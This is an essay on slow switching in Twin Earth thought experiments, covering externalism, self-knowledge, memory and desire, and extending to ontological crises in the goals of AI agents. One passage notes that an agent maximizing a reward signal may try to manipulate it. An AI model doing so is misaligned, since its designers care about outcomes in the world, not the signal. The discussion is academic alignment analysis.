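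Burge grants that this traveler may not know whether he was thinking about water or twin water yesterday. To find out, he may need facts about his past surroundings. Burge thinks the question is easier in the present tense. In a passage that Mulnix quotes, he says that if the traveler asks whether he is *now* thinking about water or twin water, the answer is "obviously 'both'", because he uses both concepts in asking. That seems right, but it doesn't help the traveler find out which he was thinking about yesterday.

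Boghossian says in *Content and Self-Knowledge* that the traveler has to discover where he was at the time and how long he had been there. He needs both facts because a concept changes only some time after a move. In the figures invented for Oscar, the change took about three to seventeen years. A traveler who moved every eight years could therefore know the date of every move and still be unsure what he meant by "water" for much of his life.

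### Why looking inward does not help

The American philosopher Donald Davidson, whom Boghossian quotes, drew an analogy with sunburn. A burn counts as sunburn only if the sun caused it. A lamp could leave skin in exactly the same condition, and a doctor who examined only the skin could not tell which had caused the burn. Davidson considered this a bad model of how people know their own thoughts, since they don't find out what they are thinking by examining themselves. But it is a good model of Oscar's difficulty in finding out whether he has been switched, because that depends on what caused his present condition.

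Oscar's captors may have moved him to Twin Earth ten years ago, or he may never have left Earth. The thought experiment assumes that his inner state today is the same in both cases, so any test of his inner state alone must give the same result in both. Concentrating harder, repeating the test every morning or going through his memories one by one would not help. A perfect brain scan would not help either, so the difficulty does not come from a weakness in introspection.

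Boghossian argues that if a thought's content depends on its role in reasoning and behavior, a person cannot tell a water thought from a gin thought just by inspecting it, because causes and effects show up only over time. But someone who kept track of himself for a week would find that water thoughts tend to come before baths and gin thoughts before martinis. Oscar would find no such difference between water thoughts and twin-water thoughts, however long he kept track, because both kinds lead to baths.

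Bayes's rule, which tells us how much to change a probability in light of new evidence, makes the point exact. Let *p* be the probability that Oscar has been switched, before he takes any test. Let *h* be the test's hit rate, which is the chance of a positive result if he has been switched, and let *f* be its false-alarm rate, which is the chance of a positive result if he hasn't. After a positive result, the probability that he has been switched is

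*ph* / (*ph* + (1 − *p*)*f*).

If a test depends only on his inner state, *h* and *f* are equal, so they cancel and the probability is still *p*. The table gives illustrative numbers for 10,000 people in Oscar's position, of whom 100 have been switched. The inward test is positive 60% of the time whether or not a person has been switched, while each outside test has a 95% hit rate and a 5% false alarm rate.

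| Positive results so far | Switched people with these results | Other people with these results | Probability of a switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 9,900 | 1% |
| One inward test | 60 | 5,940 | 1% |
| One outside test | 95 | 495 | About 16% |
| Two independent outside tests | About 90 | About 25 | About 78% |

After one positive result from a good outside test, the probability of a switch is still only about 16%, because switches are rare and most positive results are false alarms. A second positive result makes a switch more likely than not, but only if the two tests are independent. If two laboratories ran the tests with the same mislabeled reference sample, the second would repeat the first one's mistakes, and its result would not raise the probability.

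An externalist might object that the two histories give Oscar different evidence, because he is aware of thinking about water if he stayed on Earth and about twin water if he moved. Even so, he would reason in the same words either way: "I am thinking about water, and water is what people drank where I grew up, so nobody has moved me." He would therefore deny the switch in both histories, so he could not detect a switch this way.

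All this assumes that the inner states match, which they seldom do in real cases. An American who knows salad greens well would soon notice that British shops sell a different plant as "chicory". She could then work out from memory alone that something had changed, but only because she had seen both plants and could tell them apart.

### Samples, tests, records and witnesses

Oscar's best evidence would be a sealed flask he filled before the move. A chemist could compare its contents with the liquid from his tap and find that they differ, without using the word "water". On Heal's account, the old specimens set the standard for Oscar's word. Most of them, like the pond he skated on, are now out of reach, but he still has the flask.

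The words on the flask's label can shift in reference, unlike the liquid inside, which does not refer to anything. If the label reads "from the pier", Oscar has to know that this means the pier on Earth and not the matching pier where he now swims. He also has to know that nobody has refilled the flask.

A chemical test of his tap water would tell him what he drinks now, but he also needs to know what he used to drink. If he remembers from school that water is H2O and the laboratory reports that his tap water is XYZ, the mismatch would be good evidence of a switch. But Twin Earth's chemists might use "hydrogen" and "oxygen" for the ingredients of XYZ and write its formula as "H2O", so their report would match what he remembers. An experiment would be safer to rely on than a formula. An electric current splits H2O into two gases, one with twice the volume of the other. If his tap water gave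 off three gases, he would have reason to suspect a switch, because "two", "twice" and "gas" are unlikely to change their reference in a move.

Oscar could learn from dated records when he moved, though his own diary might not help much. "Spent the whole year in London" could describe a year in either of two cities, and he might read "the water was cold" with whatever concept he has now. A dated log of each journey, kept by his captors, would be much better. With it, Burge's traveler could work out which concepts he had in most decades, except during the periods after each move when his concepts had not yet settled. He could also learn from the log which planet he is on now. Brueckner holds that without knowing this, he is not justified in his beliefs about his past thoughts.

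Someone could also tell Oscar what happened, but he would need to know how that person uses words. The people of Twin Earth call their planet "Earth", so a neighbor who says "you have been living on Earth" and a captor from our planet who says "you have been living on Twin Earth" seem to disagree, although both are right. The captor could avoid the confusion by saying, "You fell asleep in one place on the third of May and woke up in another."

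Each of these checks relies on something the move did not change, such as a physical sample, a number, a date or a description that picks out the same place for both speakers. Captors who emptied the flask, replaced the diary and kept quiet could leave Oscar with nothing to check. His estimate would then stay at 1%, even though the switch had happened.

### Knowing about the switches without knowing the dates

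Suppose that Oscar has learned about the switches from someone he trusts but has no evidence about their dates. Goldberg's argument that needs no premise about memory applies to this case. It uses what he calls the principle of knowing identification, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out, and runs as follows:

1. If a person recognizes that her words or beliefs have more than one relevant interpretation, and she has nothing to decide between them, then she does not know their content.
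2. Oscar recognizes that "I am thinking that water is wet" could express a thought about water or a thought about twin water, and that both interpretations are relevant.
3. Nothing available to him from the armchair decides between them.
4. So he does not know from the armchair what he is thinking.

Before Oscar knows about the switches, he satisfies the third premise but not the second. He would therefore lose knowledge by learning about them.

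The case of Suzy, who grew up with two meanings of "billion", makes Goldberg's principle plausible. Suppose she learns that the word has two values, and then recalls reading somewhere that a company was worth $2 billion. She can sincerely repeat the sentence, but she doesn't know how much money it refers to until she finds out where she read it.

Brueckner replied in 1999 that Oscar lacks only comparative knowledge and can still truly judge that he is thinking that water is wet. Suzy's case does not refute this reply, because she is trying to interpret a sentence she once read, not to say what she is thinking now. Goldberg could answer that the reply would be adequate if Oscar had never heard of the switches, but that Oscar now knows of a rival interpretation and cannot rule it out. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls it contentious to say that Oscar still has armchair knowledge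 in this case. Brueckner published a further rebuttal in 2000.

Brueckner seems to be right about the bare self-ascription, since learning about the switches does not make it any less certain to be true. But it does change how Oscar ought to reason. While Peter knew nothing of Twin Earth, we could excuse him for combining a memory of one singer with a belief about another, but he would be careless to keep doing so without checking after he learned about his move.

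Goldberg's argument also bears on Descartes, since a person who seriously considers whether a demon is deceiving him is in much the same position as the informed traveler. But Goldberg's principle applies only if the possibility of deception is relevant, and merely imagining a demon may not make it relevant.

### Whether the doubt makes sense

The replacement view makes it hard to see how Oscar can put his doubt into words. On that view he now has only the concept of twin water, so he cannot use his old concept to ask whether he has lost it. Boghossian says in a note to *Content and Self-Knowledge* that Oscar must still rule out the other thought, just as he would have to rule out forgeries even if he lacked the concept of counterfeit money. This may be right about what knowledge requires, but a traveler who wants to investigate needs a question he can ask.

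The philosopher Gary Ebbs argued in 1996 that externalists cannot coherently raise a general doubt about what their own words express. He and Brueckner debated this for more than fifteen years. In *Debating Self-Knowledge*, a 2012 collection of their essays, they use the term "minimal self-knowledge" for knowing, without investigating the world, what thoughts one's own utterances express. Brueckner thinks externalism raises a coherent and serious worry about whether people have this knowledge, while Ebbs thinks the worry only seems to make sense.

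A skeptic who thinks he might be in Oscar's position has to apply the story to himself. In the version in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, adapted here to Oscar's usual sentence, he accepts three premises:

1. If I am on Twin Earth, my sentence "water is wet" expresses the thought that twin water is wet.
2. If I am on Earth, my sentence "water is wet" expresses the thought that water is wet.
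3. I cannot know from the armchair which of these thoughts my sentence expresses.

Ebbs points out that the skeptic himself uses the words "water is wet" at the end of the second premise. If the third premise is true, he does not know without empirical investigation what thought those words express, so he does not know what the second premise means. A person can hardly be justified in accepting a claim without knowing what it is. The skeptic therefore cannot accept the third premise and still be justified in accepting the second.

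Brueckner answered in 1997 that the skeptic does not need to know which thought the second premise expresses, because he can see that the premise is true either way. "Water is wet" seems to express the thought that water is wet, whatever "water" refers to.

In 2001 Ebbs described a "weird world" in which the skeptic's second premise is false. H2O fills the lakes there, and the skeptic's word "water" refers to it as usual, but his word "Earth" refers to Twin Earth and not to the planet he is standing on. His second premise then means that if he is on Twin Earth, his sentence expresses the thought that H2O is wet. As a claim about what his words would express if he lived on Twin Earth, this is false, because there they would express a thought about XYZ. He cannot tell by reflection alone that he is not in such a world, so reflection alone cannot make him sure that the second premise is true.

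A slow switch could produce something very like the weird world. A woman who grew up on Twin Earth might have lived on our planet for ten years without knowing it. Her word "water" may already refer to the H2O she drinks every day. Her word "Earth" may change more slowly, since most of what she knows about "Earth" as a planet comes from her childhood schoolbooks. For some years, "water" could have its new reference while "Earth" still has its old one.

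Brueckner's next reply, in 2003, was a dilemma. If the skeptic's sentence "water is wet" expresses the thought he takes it to express, his second premise is true and his argument stands. If it does not, he has a false belief about the content of his own thought, so he does not know that content. Self-knowledge seems to be threatened either way. Brueckner also suggested that the skeptic could assume for the sake of argument that he has self-knowledge, and then show that this assumption defeats itself.

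Ebbs answered in 2005 that neither move saves the original argument, since nobody can be justified in accepting all of its premises at once. Two years later Brueckner proposed using the dilemma instead, as a separate argument for the same skeptical conclusion. But the first half of the dilemma still needs the third premise, and in 2012 Ebbs asked what justifies it. The skeptic presumably accepts it because he thinks his sentence might express a thought other than the one it expresses on Earth, that water is wet. But saying this relies on the second premise, which he has already admitted might be false. Brueckner responds in the book's last chapter, where he tries to state when reasoning undermines itself. The 2024 revision of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy concludes that the skeptic still faces a worry of this kind.

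This exchange stems from a disagreement about where a doubt can start. In *Debating Self-Knowledge*, Ebbs argues that people cannot raise the challenge unless they take themselves to be competent with their words, and that this competence requires some beliefs about the world. Once they rely on those beliefs, he says, they cannot make sense of the idea that their words express different thoughts from the ones they suppose. Brueckner wants to set all such beliefs aside and see what is left.

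Ebbs has the stronger argument against someone who doubts all his words at once, because that person has no words left to state the doubt. But Oscar can doubt one word while relying on others. He can ask, "Does my word 'water' refer to the liquid I swam in before the third of May, or to the liquid in this glass?" He mentions the suspect word without using it, and he picks out the two liquids in other terms. If he later came to doubt "liquid" or "May", he would need other words to ask about those.

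Other people can find out that someone's words have changed reference, even if Ebbs is right that no one can coherently doubt all of his own words. A wife can report that her husband is asleep, though he cannot report it himself. In the same way, the captor who keeps the log can describe in her own words how the reference of Oscar's word "water" changed, whether or not Oscar could have suspected it.

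## Desires and goals whose object has changed

If a switch changes what Oscar's thoughts about water are about, it also changes what he wants when he wants water. A desire has content, as a belief does, and it is satisfied if the world turns out as its content describes. For an externalist, then, what would satisfy a desire depends partly on the surroundings. Burge's self-verifying judgments do not extend to desires, so they do not protect Oscar from error about what he wants.

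A person can feel content without getting what they wanted. On his first morning on Twin Earth, Oscar wakes up thirsty and wants a glass of water. He drinks a glass of XYZ and his thirst goes away. But his concept of water still refers to H2O, so he has not had the water he wanted. This sounds pedantic because people mostly want water to quench their thirst or get clean, and XYZ does both. So Oscar satisfies his further desire, to stop being thirsty, but not his desire for water.

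A switch matters more when someone wants a thing for its own sake. Peter, the opera lover in Boghossian's example, might have longed on Earth to hear Pavarotti sing again. On Twin Earth he hears Twin Pavarotti and goes home delighted, but he has not heard the man he longed to hear. Similarly, if Oscar left a daughter on Earth, he may spend ten years trying to make her double happy.

### An old wish and a new one

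Suppose that Oscar, while still on Earth, wished to drink water one day from his own well. Ten years after moving to Twin Earth, he digs a well and drinks the XYZ that comes up. That afternoon he wants a glass of water with his lunch, and he gets XYZ again. The table shows what would fulfill each wish on three views of the switch.

| View of the switch | The old wish, for a well | The new wish, for a glass | Would he notice that a wish had failed? |
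|---|---|---|---|
| Replacement | H2O when he formed it, but he now has a wish for XYZ in its place | XYZ | No. His present wish comes true, and he can no longer think about the original one |
| Addition | H2O | XYZ | No. The old wish fails, but he believes that it has come true |
| Mixed concept, widened after the move | H2O when he formed it, either liquid now | Either liquid | No. Both wishes come true by his present standard, which is looser than the one he started with |

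On the replacement view, it is hard to say whether the old wish failed or ceased to exist. If a boy wants to be a sailor and grows up to be a happy dentist, we don't usually say that his wish failed, because he gave it up. But Oscar never gave his up, and he would sincerely say that he has wanted the same thing for more than ten years.

On the addition view, Oscar makes a practical version of Peter's mistake about the two singers. He wants water from his own well, believes there is water under the field, and concludes that digging will get him what he wants. But his wish is about H2O and his belief is about XYZ, so digging will not satisfy the wish.

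If it is indeterminate which liquid he refers to, it is also indeterminate whether the well fulfills his wish. Oddly, a drink containing some of each liquid would clearly fulfill it, because the drink would contain what he wanted on either reading.

On any of these views, Oscar would notice if the well were dry. He overlooks a failure to get what he wanted only when he gets its local counterpart instead.

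### Debts and plans

The person who receives a promise also has a say in what counts as keeping it. Suppose the metal that people on Twin Earth call "gold" is also a different element from our gold. A week before the move, Oscar borrowed a hundred grams of gold from his brother and promised to repay him in gold. On Twin Earth he saves up a hundred grams of the local metal. His captors then take him home, again without his knowledge, and he gives the metal to his brother.

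By now Oscar's word "gold" may refer to the metal from Twin Earth. If so, he speaks truly when he says "here is your hundred grams of gold", but his brother can still complain. What Oscar owes depends on what they agreed to, and when they made the agreement they both used "gold" for the metal on Earth. A later change in Oscar's concept cannot alter the debt, just as a tenant cannot lower his rent by coming to use "hundred" for eighty. On the replacement view, Oscar owes something that he can no longer think about under its old name.

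He may still be able to think about the metal he borrowed in another way, just as he can think of H2O as the stuff he used to mix with gin. He could remember his debt as "the kind of metal my brother lent me". That description would pick out the right metal even if his word "gold" now referred to a different one.

Plans depend on memory, even though they involve no second party. *Memory and Commitment to Do*, an essay on the philosophy of memory, argues that people could not assemble furniture or act on yesterday's plan if they kept reconsidering what to do. They have to keep a commitment in long-term memory until they carry it out, and recall it when making other plans that might conflict with it.

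Oscar's plan for the well is stable in this sense, since he never reconsiders it, but it may not remain the same plan. That depends on whether memory preserves its content. If Burge is right that it does, Oscar carries out his old plan with the wrong liquid. If Ludlow's early view is right, the stored plan has come to be about XYZ, and Oscar succeeds at a plan he never made.

Oscar may also think his plans conflict when they do not. If he resolved on Earth to leave all his water to his niece, he may feel guilty about selling XYZ on Twin Earth, although his resolution covered only water.

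### When the theory changes and the world stays the same

In a slow switch, the surroundings change but the traveler's picture of the world does not. Oscar expected water to boil when heated and to put out fires, and on Twin Earth he still expects this and is still right. A goal can also stop referring to its original object when the surroundings stay the same but the agent's world model changes. A world model is the agent's representation of what exists and how it behaves, which the agent uses to predict and plan.

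Chemists changed their theory of water between 1750 and 1850, but on Putnam's view people who wanted water wanted the same liquid before and after. It is harder to say what someone wants if nothing in the new theory clearly corresponds to the old object of their desire, or if two things do.

This problem interests people who design artificial agents, since they may have to specify a goal before the agent has learned what the world is like. In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, de Blanc (2011) assumes that the goal is a utility function, which assigns each state in the agent's world model a number for how good it is. If the agent replaces its model, the function still covers only the old states. De Blanc calls the model an "ontology" and this situation an ontological crisis. He does not discuss Twin Earth, and the comparison with slow switching is not his.

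In one of his examples, an agent that knows only classical physics aims to keep a region of space at a certain temperature, which it calculates from the motion of atoms. If it then adopts a quantum model in which atoms are not basic objects, and perhaps do not appear at all, it is no longer obvious how to score a state against that goal.

A designer could avoid the crisis by defining the goal in terms of what the agent senses, because the possible sequences of inputs stay the same when the theory changes. AIXI, a theoretical agent described by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter, works this way and tries to maximize a reward signal. De Blanc finds this unsatisfactory because builders care about what the agent does to the world, and the signal is only a stand-in that the agent may try to manipulate.

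A goal of this sort would survive a slow switch too. If Oscar had only ever wanted the taste and feel of water, he would lose nothing by moving to Twin Earth. But he would also lose nothing if someone produced that taste and feel by stimulating his brain, without any liquid.

### Counting diamonds

Arbital's *Ontology identification problem*, a page from an online encyclopedia about making AI systems pursue the right goals, works through an example that looks easier than most. The agent's goal is to turn as much of the universe as possible into diamond. The amount of diamond is the number of carbon atoms bonded to four other carbon atoms, so what the designers want seems clear.

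Suppose an agent's programmers know about atoms but not what is inside them. In the agent's model, a carbon atom is a basic object of type 6, with a list of the atoms it is bonded to. The utility function counts the type-6 objects whose lists contain exactly four other type-6 objects. Then physicists discover the nucleus. A sensible agent would conclude that a carbon atom is really a six-proton nucleus with its electrons, and would count those instead. Arbital calls this step "utility rebinding" and says nobody has a general rule for it.

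The page also describes what might happen without such a rule. An agent that can consider only universes made of basic atoms would still have to explain the results of quantum experiments. Its simplest explanation would be that a giant computer made of basic atoms is simulating quantum physics and controlling what the agent's camera shows. The agent would then try to increase the amount of diamond in the universe outside the simulation. In effect, it would care only about diamonds made of basic carbon, which do not exist.

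A goal could lose its object long before anyone discovers new physics. A realistic agent would represent the world differently for different tasks, thinking about wings when it designs an airplane and about atoms when it does chemistry. If it found a more efficient way to represent diamonds, a utility function written for the old representation might no longer identify them.

A commenter on the page objects that the problem comes only from the toy example, since no sensible designer would build an agent by writing a definition of diamond into a fixed model of the world. The commenter argues that an agent that had learned from experience what a word refers to could find the referent under a new theory in the same way, and adds that the philosopher Nick Bostrom independently had the same response.

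The objection is strong where the new theory offers one obvious candidate, such as nuclei with six protons, but weaker where an old category splits. Carbon-14 has two more neutrons than ordinary carbon but forms the same bonds. Arbital compares asking whether a diamond made of it would count as a diamond to asking whether a chimpanzee counts as a person. An agent that had never heard of neutrons would have had no opportunity to learn the answer, even if it had learned to recognize diamonds well.

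### Matching an old model to a new one

De Blanc tries to translate a utility function from an agent's old model to its new one by comparing how the two models behave. His method applies to models with a finite number of states. At each step the agent acts, and the model moves to a new state with a probability that depends on the action and the previous state. The agent then receives an observation, whose probability depends on the new state.

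The method constructs a map, *φ*, from each state of the new model to one or more states of the old one, with a probability for each. The utility of a new state is the average utility of the old states it maps to, weighted by those probabilities. A second map, *φ*⁻¹, goes from the old model to the new one, but it need not be an exact inverse of *φ*.

De Blanc chooses the two maps so that each model can stand in for the other as well as possible. Suppose the agent wants to know what will happen if it moves left. It can work this out in the new model directly. It can also translate its present state into the old model, make the prediction there and translate the result back. The two answers should be close, and the same should hold in the other direction. The models should also predict nearly the same observations. The method adds up the remaining mismatches and looks for the maps that make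 this total as small as possible:

Σₓ *D*(*T*₁ˣ ‖ *φ*⁻¹*T*₀ˣ*φ*) + *D*(*A*₁ ‖ *A*₀*φ*) + Σₓ *D*(*T*₀ˣ ‖ *φT*₁ˣ*φ*⁻¹) + *D*(*A*₀ ‖ *A*₁*φ*⁻¹)

Here *T*ˣ contains the probabilities of moving between states after action *x*, *A* contains the probabilities of each observation, and the subscripts 0 and 1 mark the old and new models. *D* is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how badly one set of probabilities approximates another.

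De Blanc tested this on an agent that believes it is in a corridor of four squares. The agent can step left or right, and it can see only whether it is at the left end, at the right end or somewhere in between. Its goal is to stand at the right end. It then learns that the corridor has five squares. A search program started from random maps and kept making small improvements. In the best of ten runs, it found this map:

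| Square in the new corridor | Square in the old corridor | Utility if the goal is the right end | Utility if the goal were the old second square |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, about equally likely | 0 | About 0.5 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 0 |

The agent should still go to the right-hand end, as most people would expect. The last column applies the same map to a goal that is not in de Blanc's paper. For that goal, the middle square is half as good as the second. De Blanc describes his method as ad hoc and too slow for large models, and hopes others will find better ones.

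### A tank that could hold either liquid

The corridor is an easy case because the agent can see when it has reached an end. Suppose instead that an agent looks after a tank. Its old model has two states, "water in the tank" with utility 1 and "tank empty" with utility 0. Its makers then install a model in which "water in the tank" splits into "H2O in the tank" and "XYZ in the tank". The agent's sensors measure level, temperature and flow. The two liquids give the same readings and respond the same way to every pump and valve, so the two new states predict the same observations.

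The new utility function has to assign a number to each liquid. Three pairs of numbers fit the old goal, with H2O first:

| Utilities of H2O and XYZ | What the old goal was about on this reading | Score for a tank of H2O | Score for a tank of XYZ |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | H2O only | 1 | 0 |
| (0, 1) | XYZ only | 0 | 1 |
| (1, 1) | Either liquid | 1 | 1 |

Each pair gives the value 1 to something the old model would have classed as water in the tank, and the old goal did not distinguish any more finely than that. The agent's records do not help it choose between the pairs, because a year of readings from a tank of H2O would be the same as a year from a tank of XYZ. A chemist could tell the agent which liquid is in the tank today, but the agent would still not know which pair to use.

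De Blanc's method gives both new states utility 1, because both behave just as the old state did and the map sends both to it. But it would give the same utilities if the agent's makers had cared only about H2O, or only about XYZ. The method compares the structure of the two models, and swapping the names of the two liquids doesn't change that structure. (De Blanc requires this, since he wants the labels on the states to make no difference.) Matching predictions therefore cannot show whether the old goal was H2O, XYZ or either. At most it supplies a default, that states are equally good if they lead to the same observations. Oscar would reject that default if someone applied it to his daughter and her double.

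An agent could also give each of the three pairs a one-third chance of being right. Both liquids would then score two thirds, and the agent would fill the tank with whichever was cheaper. Arbital recommends asking the programmers about such ambiguities rather than averaging over them, but warns that the agent's concept of a programmer may have the same problem. If the old model described programmers as made of basic carbon atoms, the agent may be unable to find any. Oscar can ask about his word "water" because he can rely on other words, and the agent similarly needs a way to find the programmers that still works under the new theory.

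The agent's goal could be written as "keep water in the tank" before and after the change, whichever pair the agent uses. With (1, 0), the agent would replace XYZ with H2O if it could. With (0, 1), it would replace H2O with XYZ, and with (1, 1) it would leave either liquid alone. So an unchanged symbol in the goal does not show that the goal has stayed the same.

### Whether the new goal is a legitimate heir

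Most changes of theory do not seem to disturb people's goals. Someone who learns that a table is mostly empty space still wants a table. Arbital's *Rescuing the utility function* proposes that if something we value turns out to consist of something else, we should by default value that something else in the same way. In its example, people who want the world to be warm learn that heat is the disordered motion of particles. They could despair because the universe contains no basic heat, or they could conclude that heat is real and that they now know what it consists of. The page recommends the second response but does not claim that people must react that way.

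The rule works well when one thing turns out to consist of one other thing. The page also considers people who had valued the "heat" of chili peppers and the heat of a fireplace as one kind of warmth. By default they would keep valuing both, but learning that the two differ might reasonably change how they feel about one of them. In the tank example, this default would favor (1, 1), but only if the old category covered both liquids. On Putnam's view, XYZ was never water, so a person on Earth in 1750 who wanted water would have no reason to start wanting XYZ as well.

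In an online discussion of the post *which values are stable under ontology*, Thane Ruthenis suggests that real values always survive a change of theory. A child looks forward to a cake but comes home to find that his mother was too busy to bake it. He is disappointed, but he still values cake. Likewise, Ruthenis says, people who lose their faith change their beliefs about what exists, then look for other things in the world that they value.

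Another participant replies that a believer who loses her faith may be the same person but is no longer the same agent. The earlier believer would not accept the later one as a "legitimate heir", even if the later one claims to be her heir and denies that much has changed. Ruthenis answers that religions encourage believers to think this way, so their refusal proves little.

The idea of an heir also applies to Oscar, though nobody in that discussion mentions him. His present wish for XYZ could be a legitimate successor to his old wish for H2O, because it grew out of the old wish through the ordinary workings of language and serves the same needs. Before the move, he probably would not have minded hearing that he would one day drink a different liquid that was just as good, but he would have minded very much hearing that he would devote himself to another man's daughter and call her by his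 own daughter's name.

The answer also depends on when we ask Oscar. Under Goldberg's test, we interpret him by what he would disavow if he learned about the switch now. After ten years, he may love the girl on Twin Earth and refuse to disavow anything, although he would have been horrified before the switch. Neither reaction automatically overrules the other. With the gold, we could settle the matter by asking what his brother had agreed to. For an artificial agent, the people who gave it the goal seem to have a claim like the brother's, so it would not be enough for the agent to accept the new goal as a successor to the old one.

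### What an artificial system's goal is about

Whether an artificial agent could undergo a slow switch depends on what its representations refer to. Cappelen and Dever (2021), in *Making AI Intelligible*, defend externalism about AI systems. They argue that looking for a neural network's content in its internal computations is like looking for a banknote's value in its threads. Their main example is SmartCredit, an imaginary program that assesses loan applicants. Its output means "high risk" because its programmers trained it on cases that people had labeled as high or low risk, and corrected it when its answers did not match the labels.

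Cappelen and Dever apply Evans's account of names to the data that a program holds about an individual. A file is about Lucie, an applicant, if she is the dominant source of the information in it, even if some of the information is wrong. As more of the data come from someone else, the file can come to refer to that person, just as "Turnip" came to refer to the hermit in Evans's example. Cappelen and Dever think the reference can also shift without any change in the data, because which source is dominant depends partly on what the users care about.

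Another of their examples is a program that predicts which loans people will fail to repay. Its owner changes the feedback so that the program learns from how much money each decision cost the bank. Afterwards it is worse at predicting which borrowers will default. But if its "yes" now means "safe from a *costly* default", it may be making no more mistakes than before. Oscar's remark about the glass changed similarly, from false on his first morning to true ten years later.

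A change of category can also be a malfunction. Cappelen and Dever imagine a cancer detector that keeps adjusting its own categories after its training ends. It might get better at finding cancer, switch to a more useful medical category, or start tracking a meaningless pattern in blood chemistry. They don't think a simple appeal to the program's causal history can settle in each case whether its output is still about cancer.

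One proposal for deciding between versions of externalism is to choose the one that gives interpreters the most knowledge. What an AI system refers to would then depend partly on what people want to find out from it. Boghossian objected to a similar view of human thought on the grounds that the interpreters' own thoughts must get their content from somewhere. The objection is weaker here, since the interpreters are people and the systems are their tools. But Cappelen and Dever (2025) argue in *Going Whole Hog* that ChatGPT is a complete cognitive agent that can have aims of its own. If they are right, it seems odd for its users' interests to partly determine what it aims at.

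The examples in Cappelen and Dever's earlier book mostly concern what a system's outputs are about. The claim that a slow switch could also change a planning agent's goal extrapolates from their view. Suppose someone copies the tank agent's program from Earth to a computer on Twin Earth. Cappelen and Dever discuss a similar case, a network trained on photographs of ducks in Oslo and then emailed to Austin, and they suspect that many questions about such cases have no answer until people decide how to talk about these systems. If Evans's account applies, the copy's goal would still be about H2O on the first day, because all its information about "water" came from Earth. If the copy went on learning from tanks on Twin Earth, XYZ would eventually become the dominant source of that information, and the goal would be about XYZ although nobody had edited it. But if the copy learned nothing after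 its training and stored nothing about the tanks it filled, its goal would remain about H2O for as long as it ran, just as Oscar's "water" thoughts were still about H2O on his first morning.
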